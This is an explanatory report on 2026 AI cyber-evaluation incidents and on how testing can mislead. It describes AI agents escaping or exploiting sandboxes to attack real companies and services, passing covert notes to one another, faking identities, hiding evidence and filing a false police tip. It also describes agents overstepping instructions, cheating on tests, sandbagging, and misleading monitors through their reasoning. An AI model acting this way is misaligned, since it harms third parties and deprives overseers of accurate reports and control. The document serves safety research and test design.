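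| | Who it covers | Isolation and access | Monitoring and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Its own cyber tests and outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards | Hardened sandbox with no internet by default; keys outside; a check before every evaluation | Live monitor ends a run that leaves its scope and alerts a person |
| OpenAI, August | Its own frontier research, including training | More isolated sandboxes; one compromised service should not be enough to open the internet | Monitoring of reasoning; staff pause severe cases they can't rule out within 30 minutes |
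| AISI, October | Its own evaluations | Tighter controls on internet access; redesigned tests and environments | Live monitoring |
| *Securing AI testing environments*, November | Any organisation that runs higher-risk tests | Few permissions; short-lived credentials; a study of how agents could misuse access | Human oversight; rehearsed emergency shutdown |

All four combine limits on access with a way to watch a test and intervene. This is standard security practice, and ASD (2026) had already recommended overlapping layers in July, in advice for organisations that adopt agents. The four differ mainly in how a run is stopped. Under Anthropic's rules, the monitor ends it automatically, while OpenAI still relies on a person to respond to the most severe alerts. Automatic stopping is safer when an agent works quickly, but it means false alarms end more runs.

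OpenAI requires monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, it also requires monitoring of any other work with tools. During training, a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training so as not to encourage this.

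The companies also found that ordinary set-up mistakes were common. Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests and found that models had made use of badly configured sandboxes, though without compromising anything outside them. It found no model that had broken out of its sandbox software to reach outside resources. Irregular traced most of the issues it discovered to its controls on internet access. Testers can catch many such mistakes with little effort by checking the configuration before each run, but this only helps if the intended design is safe. On 7 July, AISI described an exercise in which it used advanced models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Its own incident came three weeks later, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access.

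Most of this remains voluntary. The Australian publication is guidance, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements, though its work could later inform formal standards. Developers have more direct influence over outside testers because they control access to unreleased models. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its rules, and it resumed outside cyber tests under those rules. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has said it will assess outside testers' requests for internet access and their conditions for stopping a run.

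### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

Testers would not need these layers if they could examine a program and determine in advance whether it would do harm. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that no general procedure can do this. Their proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

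Suppose someone had written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running them would harm people. Now take any program T and input I, and build a new program B that works in two steps:

1. Run T on I in a simulation that can't affect anything outside.
2. If T finishes, do something harmful.

B does harm if and only if T finishes on I, so anyone could find out whether T finishes by building B and giving it to the harm checker. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so a perfect harm checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to a superintelligent AI, which could in principle run any program, and concluded that nobody could guarantee its containment by calculating in advance whether it would do harm.

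The proof is sound, but a sandbox doesn't need a harm checker. Testers can block every outside connection without knowing what any of them is for. If B runs in this sandbox and its harmful step needs the internet, that step fails, even though the testers never learn whether T would have finished. They can also limit the run to a fixed number of steps, which always lets them find out whether a program finishes within that limit.

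The proof also concerns a checker that must be right about every program. A checker that may answer "unsure" can avoid mistakes by rejecting every doubtful case, though it will also reject many harmless programs. People can still prove things about particular programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, met its specification. Proving that a sandbox enforces a few fixed rules is a far more limited task than predicting everything a model might do inside it.

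Real test environments are much larger than seL4, though, and nobody has proved most of their code correct. Extra layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. If two barriers each failed independently in one run out of 100, both would fail in one run out of 10,000. But a shared service can undermine several barriers at once, as OpenAI's package store did when it gave agents both a path to the internet and a way to reach other runs.

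Fixed rules are also not enough once a test allows some contact with the outside. A computer can recognise a connection to an unlisted address, but it has no comparable rule for recognising harm, because the same kind of request to an approved site might fetch a manual or help with an attack. A monitor has to judge the purpose from the context, and it will sometimes be wrong. Even a fully sealed test has to release its results to people, who may run code that the model wrote.

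The sandbox's protection ends with the test, because a released model needs some outside connections to be useful. The release decision therefore has to rest partly on evidence about how the model behaves when it has a real opportunity to do harm.

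## What the failed cyber tests of 2026 showed

In several tests in 2026, agents acted on real systems that belonged to other people. At OpenAI, they broke out of a sandbox that the company had sealed and tested. In environments built by the testing firm Irregular, developers believed that the sandbox had no internet access, but it did. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, and they did not break out of its sandbox. Stronger isolation would have helped OpenAI, and a careful check of every network path should have caught the mistake in Irregular's environments. Neither would have helped AISI, because its network worked as designed.

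### A sealed sandbox, breached

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. An internal research model not intended for release mostly caused the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to a lesser extent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and said it had reduced the models' refusals and ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work for customers. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It relied on the sandbox and assumed that agents could use the package store only to install software.

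Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, the units that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other online services. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both problems around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the store, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity took the store down. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7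 July. The next day agents were back on the internet. The leaders responsible for the response had not realised how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's systems set off an investigation, and a day later the company found evidence that the intruder was probably its own agents.

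The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answer to their task, which they had found by cheating. But some had read online that the benchmark also checks how a model reached its answer, so they kept looking for the intended solution, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### Sandboxes open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. All six were capture-the-flag tasks in environments built by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms they did have it, and neither firm knew. Anthropic had turned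 off its classifiers and its usual monitoring for misuse, but had not removed the models' safety training.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a company that happened to share the invented target's name. The model reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's real data and, according to Anthropic's later account, deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. The model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter that firm's database. In the sixth run, the target machine shut down on schedule, and an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems instead.

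Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR's independent investigation. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task. The first search had missed these records because it did not identify every test with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else as severe.

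Other developers had also used Irregular's environments. On 29 July the firm told OpenAI about a case much like that of Opus 4.7. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model, also told that it had no internet access, had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of an invented target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Meta had a related case in an Irregular environment. Developers often hire outside testers to get a separate view of their models, but when several developers hire the same firm, one mistake in its set-up can affect them all.

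### Internet access granted on purpose

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. It expected the agents to use the internet to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents used it to take unauthorised actions against real people and organisations or on outside services. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

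In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to win over its maintainer, who refused the code. When people challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged real people to try to persuade them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases this had depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. It used outside accounts and services that the task didn't require, and placed attack material where it was reachable from the public internet, though the set-up did not work.

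Anthropic also found problems outside cyber testing. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes models that ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in its cyber incidents.

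On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, used a Philadelphia police form to submit a made-up report of having seen someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. The model was working on a test in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned the murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic discovered the false report 72 days later.

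### How often agents went out of bounds

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats AISI's finding that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3%. If the two models were equally likely to take such actions, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they were not. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them. In its one run with unauthorised actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The first Mythos 5 agent to take unauthorised actions may therefore have contributed substantially to that model's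 total of nine.

The other five models took no unauthorised actions in a total of 44 runs. This is weak evidence that they are safer, since each had only about nine runs on average. A model that took unauthorised actions as often as Mythos 5 would complete nine independent runs without doing so about 12% of the time (0.79^9).

Anthropic's first review found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Developers run these tests in very large numbers, and at that rate 10,000 runs would have a 35% chance of producing at least one break-in (1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000). Here too the runs were not all independent, because four of the six came from one faulty task. Counting those four as a single event gives three incidents, or 1 in 47,000 runs, and lowers the chance to 19%.

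AISI's and Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AISI's tests were thousands of times as dangerous. Every agent at AISI had open internet access, whereas Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which it thought a model could have obtained access. In many of those runs, the model may never have had a usable route or a reason to look for one. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI counted any unauthorised action, including failed attempts and the use of an outside account, so several of AISI's ten runs might not have counted by Anthropic's standard. AISI's figure also comes from one difficult challenge given to very capable models, whereas Anthropic's is an average over many tasks and several generations of models.

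Neither figure estimates how often a released model would do such things. Anthropic's larger search doesn't either, because most of its 481 million records came from work in which a break-in was hardly possible.

### What the cases had in common

Many of the agents that went out of bounds had no permitted way to finish. At OpenAI, the agents' messages to one another were mainly about tasks that its models had never solved. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real company, and the research model's target had shut down. At AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. Long runs also made the problem worse. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed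 its agents, the more likely they were to find and join the improvised message board, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The instructions also had gaps. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents named the systems the model was allowed to attack. AISI's prompt was better, since it listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it did not say how agents could use the internet. AISI explained that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, the part of training meant to give a model good values and judgement. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic wrote a list of forbidden actions but left one out. A list of allowed actions can be short because the tester doesn't have to foresee every bad idea an agent might have. Clear limits may still fail. One of OpenAI's agents noted that it was attacking an outside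 company and that this was arguably unauthorised, then went ahead.

Most of these tests ran without anyone watching live who could stop them. The table shows how long the testers took to learn what their agents had done to outsiders.

| Case | Began | Tester found out | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, then contact with Hugging Face |
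| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Collecting records for METR |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | A general security alarm about data leaving a test system |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | A search of test logs |

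AISI was the quickest, but its alarm came from monitoring that it had not designed to follow the test. Reviewing a sample of the records afterwards, as Anthropic usually did, is a poor way to find rare events. If six of a developer's runs contain a break-in and it reviews a random tenth of all its runs, it has a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six (1 − 0.9^6). If it reviews one run in a hundred, the chance is 6%. Victims can't be relied on to notice either. Hugging Face did, but the two companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected its models' activity.

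The testers had also judged the risks with weaker models in mind. AISI had allowed internet access by default on that basis. OpenAI had set up its package store to balance security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Anthropic pointed out that a practice network can look harmless because everything in it is invented. This was reasonable when models got stuck after a few steps. But an agent that can attack other computers is dangerous wherever it has a connection, even if the practice network holds nothing worth stealing.

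These judgements were hard to correct because nothing visibly went wrong for a long time. A badly configured sandbox causes no trouble while the models inside it lack the skill or persistence to find a way out. Each uneventful test seems to confirm that the sandbox is safe, though the models may just not have been capable enough to escape it yet. Anthropic's cyber tests began in February 2025, and its earliest known incident came about eleven months later.

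### Operational error or misaligned behaviour

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the test set-up, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been told to attack and wrongly assured that they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to take the real systems for part of the exercise. The company also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models had stopped once it identified its target as real.

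A month later Anthropic said that operational problems were not the only cause. By 9 September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned in two ways. They had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, which Anthropic called biased reasoning, and they had been reckless, pursuing a narrow task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have relied only on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The newest model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it rarely stopped when Anthropic replayed that part of the run.

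The first account already contained evidence for this less charitable reading. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. Later experiments, in which Anthropic changed the evidence the model saw, gave further reason to doubt that its belief was well founded.

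Others continued to stress the test set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the cause was an environment accidentally connected to the internet, not a model deciding to break out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Even in its revised account, Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been sealed as intended.

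The set-up explains how the agents in Irregular's environments and at AISI reached real systems, but it explains much less about what they did there. All 122 runs at AISI had internet access, and the agents took no unauthorised action in 112 of them. At OpenAI, some agents read the message board, called what they saw unethical and refused to join in. Others raised the same objection and then dropped it. One agent reasoned that it should not harm an outside company's systems and paused, but when another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, it treated this as authorisation and continued. Because agents behaved so differently under the same conditions, the conditions can't be the full cause. OpenAI's agents also had to break out of their test environment before they could do any harm outside it, so open internet access doesn't excuse what they did.

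In its August report, OpenAI called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the agents' actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks. This is a weaker claim than saying that the agents had goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents. OpenAI's case is less clear, because some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

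Anthropic also offered the reassurance that, in its four incidents, Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions or to work with other agents. At AISI, Mythos 5 did both. AISI is cautious about what this means because it can't be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and an agent that thinks it is playing a game may see deception as part of the game. But a developer can't rely on a model that behaves well only when it correctly judges that it is in the real world, particularly after training it largely on simulations.

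The dispute matters little for designing tests, since testers should seal the sandbox whichever side is right. It matters more for deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude's safeguards are on and people are not telling it to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for the most severe cases. But customers also give agents impossible tasks, vague instructions and an internet connection, and Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false report without being told to attack anyone.

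## Why a good or bad score can mislead

A high score on a capability evaluation is a bad result because it means the model can do something dangerous. In a test of tendencies, a bad result is a high rate of harmful actions. Both kinds of test can overstate or understate the danger. A developer that overestimates the danger wastes time and money on unnecessary protections, while underestimating it exposes other people to harm.

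### Cheating

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. To find cheating, AISI had a language model read the full record of each cyber run, including the tested model's reasoning, and flag suspect actions. Staff checked this monitor against examples they had found by hand. The monitor still misses some cases, so AISI's cheating rates are lower bounds.

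All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Models looked up solutions online, attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the test software for the answer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

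Asking the model about its cheating afterwards is a poor check. When AISI asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

In December 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reported that an agent can pass a test undeservedly by finding the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, or by satisfying the automatic marking without doing the task. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI caught GPT-5 three times, and o3 once, submitting answers found online. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed 5 of 498 programming tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real repairs. In one of these tasks, it switched off a failing check instead of fixing the cause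 of the failure. Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though attempts were much more common.

With a newer model, cheating made the measurement unusable. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the range was 13 to 11,400 because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

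A simpler case shows why no way of counting is right. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 10 others. It scores 60% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 56% (50 out of 90) if testers drop those 10 tasks. The true figure is between 50% and 60%, because the model might have solved some of the 10 honestly. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Dropping the tasks gives a fair estimate only if they were about as hard as the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck.

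METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI. AISI has better grounds for trusting its published capability results, because it reads the transcripts behind them by hand. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

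### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. It can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being graded, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gathered 413 records of models being tested and 333 of models working for real users, then asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

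These scores show what models can do when someone asks them. To find out what they notice unprompted, researchers can count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites both kinds of result. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment test. Internal signs of recognition appeared in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. The gap may mean that models recognise tests more often than they say so, but the evidence is weak because the 9% comes from a different test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely few mentions in its own tests, and treats such counts as a lower bound because a model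 can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is conflicting. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, and the model was suspicious in half of its episodes, the measured rate would be 31.5% when the rate in real use was 39%. But the most blatant hazards may be the easiest to recognise as tests and also the easiest to refuse, which would produce the same gap even if suspicion had no effect. In one episode the model wrote that it was probably in a test where the right answer was to refuse, and then carried out the dangerous instruction.

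An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives better evidence of cause and effect. When Anthropic suppressed its tendency to say that it was being tested, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. Both results can be true if what a model says is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

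Making a sandbox look ordinary is hard. In the April 2026 experiment in which an agent worked out that it was on AISI's research platform, staff had told the agent to learn as much as it could about its environment. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent also identified the cloud provider and the hardware, and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Most of the clues were names left in configuration files and network settings. AISI removed clues after each round, but the agent recovered the same information in other ways. Removing everything doesn't work either, because an unnaturally empty computer also looks like a test. The experiment shows what an agent can find out when told to look, but an agent busy with another task would presumably search less thoroughly.

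### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, looks safer than it is. Even without a scheming model, a dishonest developer could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests, or a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability could merely hide it from the tests.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could catch models deliberately underperforming. One team at AISI prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were honest but had odd, harmless habits. A second team, which didn't know which were which, had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them, and then another 80 in which it could train them.

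After the first phase, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar, one of the two underperformers, was the only model that should be deployed. With training allowed, they caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but they also dropped their correct suspicion of the other underperformer. They therefore got two of the five right, while calling every model honest would have got three right.

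The study covered ten methods, some of which the researchers tried only after the game, when everyone knew the answers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Raised some honest models' scores as much as the underperformers' |
| Getting the model to incriminate itself | Underperformers gave themselves away no more often than honest models |
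| Looking for internal signs of deception | Pointed to Cedar, but harmless habits set off false alarms |
| Looking for internal signs of sandbagging | About as useful as looking for deception |
| Adding noise to the model's internal activity | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Breaking internal activity into readable features | Some suspicious features, but no clear verdict |
| Training on correct answers to the same task | Restored full performance in both underperformers, but also raised some honest models |
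| Training on other tasks | Failed against models that underperformed only on certain tasks |
| Training against refusals | No effect on the underperformers |

Training an underperformer on just one correct example of the same task was enough to restore its full score. But some honest models also improved, so a jump in the score doesn't prove the model had been holding back. The auditors ran out of time to train the second underperformer on the task it was failing, and later analysis suggests that this training would have exposed it.

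The auditors' expectations contributed to false alarms, which make an honest model look more dangerous than it is. One honest model was a copy of a small model, padded to look bigger. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. A developer that expects each new model to beat the last could make the same error.

The game was harder than real life in that the underperforming models had learned the behaviour directly and did not need to reason about it, so the auditors could not detect it from the models' written reasoning. But the researchers had hidden the abilities on purpose, which may have made the game easier than real life. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often any method works.

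Later work has not produced a reliable detector of sandbagging. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, concluded that catching a fixed underperforming model does not show that a detector can catch one that adapts. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that detectors based on internal activity vary from model to model and carry over poorly to new types of deception.

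### Anthropic's rebuilt incident

After Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet during a cyber test, Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation to see whether other models would act the same way. Each model got a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by leaving the permitted scope. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the surrounding internet and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second scenario covered ordinary software work that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

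| Model | Severely harmful action in the rebuilt test | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the rebuilt test, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With 150 runs per model, each figure near 30% has a margin of about seven points either way, so the test can't separate the two newer models, although the sandbox scenario does, at 15% and 0%. A developer that ran only one of the two scenarios would get a ranking that depended on which one it chose.

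Anthropic hesitates to treat these rates as predictions. The auditor pushes models towards misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would give. Nobody knows how often real users create the same conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permission. Most importantly, the models were in a simulation, and in every run with severe harm the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24% it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors, which was a fair inference if the auditor's messages sounded machine-written. A model that breaks things it correctly believes are imaginary is less worrying than one that breaks real things.

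But Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation during the original incident, and it was wrong. When Anthropic later showed the same model each piece of evidence from that run separately, it judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, it had clearly done so for about 1%. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model committed to its plan. Adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went outside its sandbox in about 45% of the replays with added evidence, which was close to the rate without it. It avoided the original route only when it was told outright that the host was live on the public internet.

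These replays suggest that the model's stated belief had little effect on its actions. If so, its 82% in the rebuilt test may be better evidence of how it would behave towards real systems than Anthropic's caution implies. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each replay started with the model already well into its own misconduct and simulated what followed. But it seems strong enough that a developer shouldn't dismiss a bad result just because the model first wrote "this is a simulation".

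### Why the audit before release gave no warning

Anthropic audited Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour before releasing it, and the results looked acceptable. But the audit did not include a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Anthropic also wasn't tracking biased reasoning closely, so it had no measurement that would have shown an increase.

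The length of the runs probably mattered too. The incident lasted almost 1,900 actions. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. In a short test, the model makes every decision soon after reading its instructions, so it may seem more obedient than it would in a long one.

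A slightly worse score can also mislead, because a difference small enough to be noise can still be real, especially if the tests don't cover the situations where it matters most. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, including impossible tasks where the only right answer is to give up. It left these tasks out of the other version's training and also penalised unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Staff found this version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing those tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

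### Saturated tests and unprotected models

Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show that one model is more dangerous than another, and a large jump in ability looks like no change. Estimates also become unreliable near the top of a test's range. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. The 270-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore an extrapolation far beyond any task METR gave the model.

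Testing a model without safeguards makes the released product look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute says the conditions of its July tests did not match how the public can access the models. Anthropic checked whether its usual protections would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifier that screens risky actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two.

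### What testers can do

To prevent cheating, CAISI recommends closing loopholes, putting clear rules in the prompt and agreeing for each benchmark what agents may use. It also recommends using AI tools to read transcripts, though a model's reasoning can mislead them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. For another model, however, the same monitor caught the problem only because the reasoning contained an admission. It therefore makes sense to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning. If some cheating remains, testers can publish the score under each way of counting the cheating, as METR did. If the choice of method would move the model across a threshold, they can repair and rerun the tasks.

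Testers can't yet prevent evaluation awareness, but they can measure it. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Testers with access to a model's internals, which most outside testers lack, can also try to stop this awareness from changing the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users.

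Taylor and colleagues advise developers to counter sandbagging by training the model on correct examples of the task before scoring it. The developer can then use the higher score without deciding whether the earlier one was deliberate. Such training is easy for exam questions, where testers know the answers, but it would not have been possible for AISI's Zero Energy range before a model first solved it.

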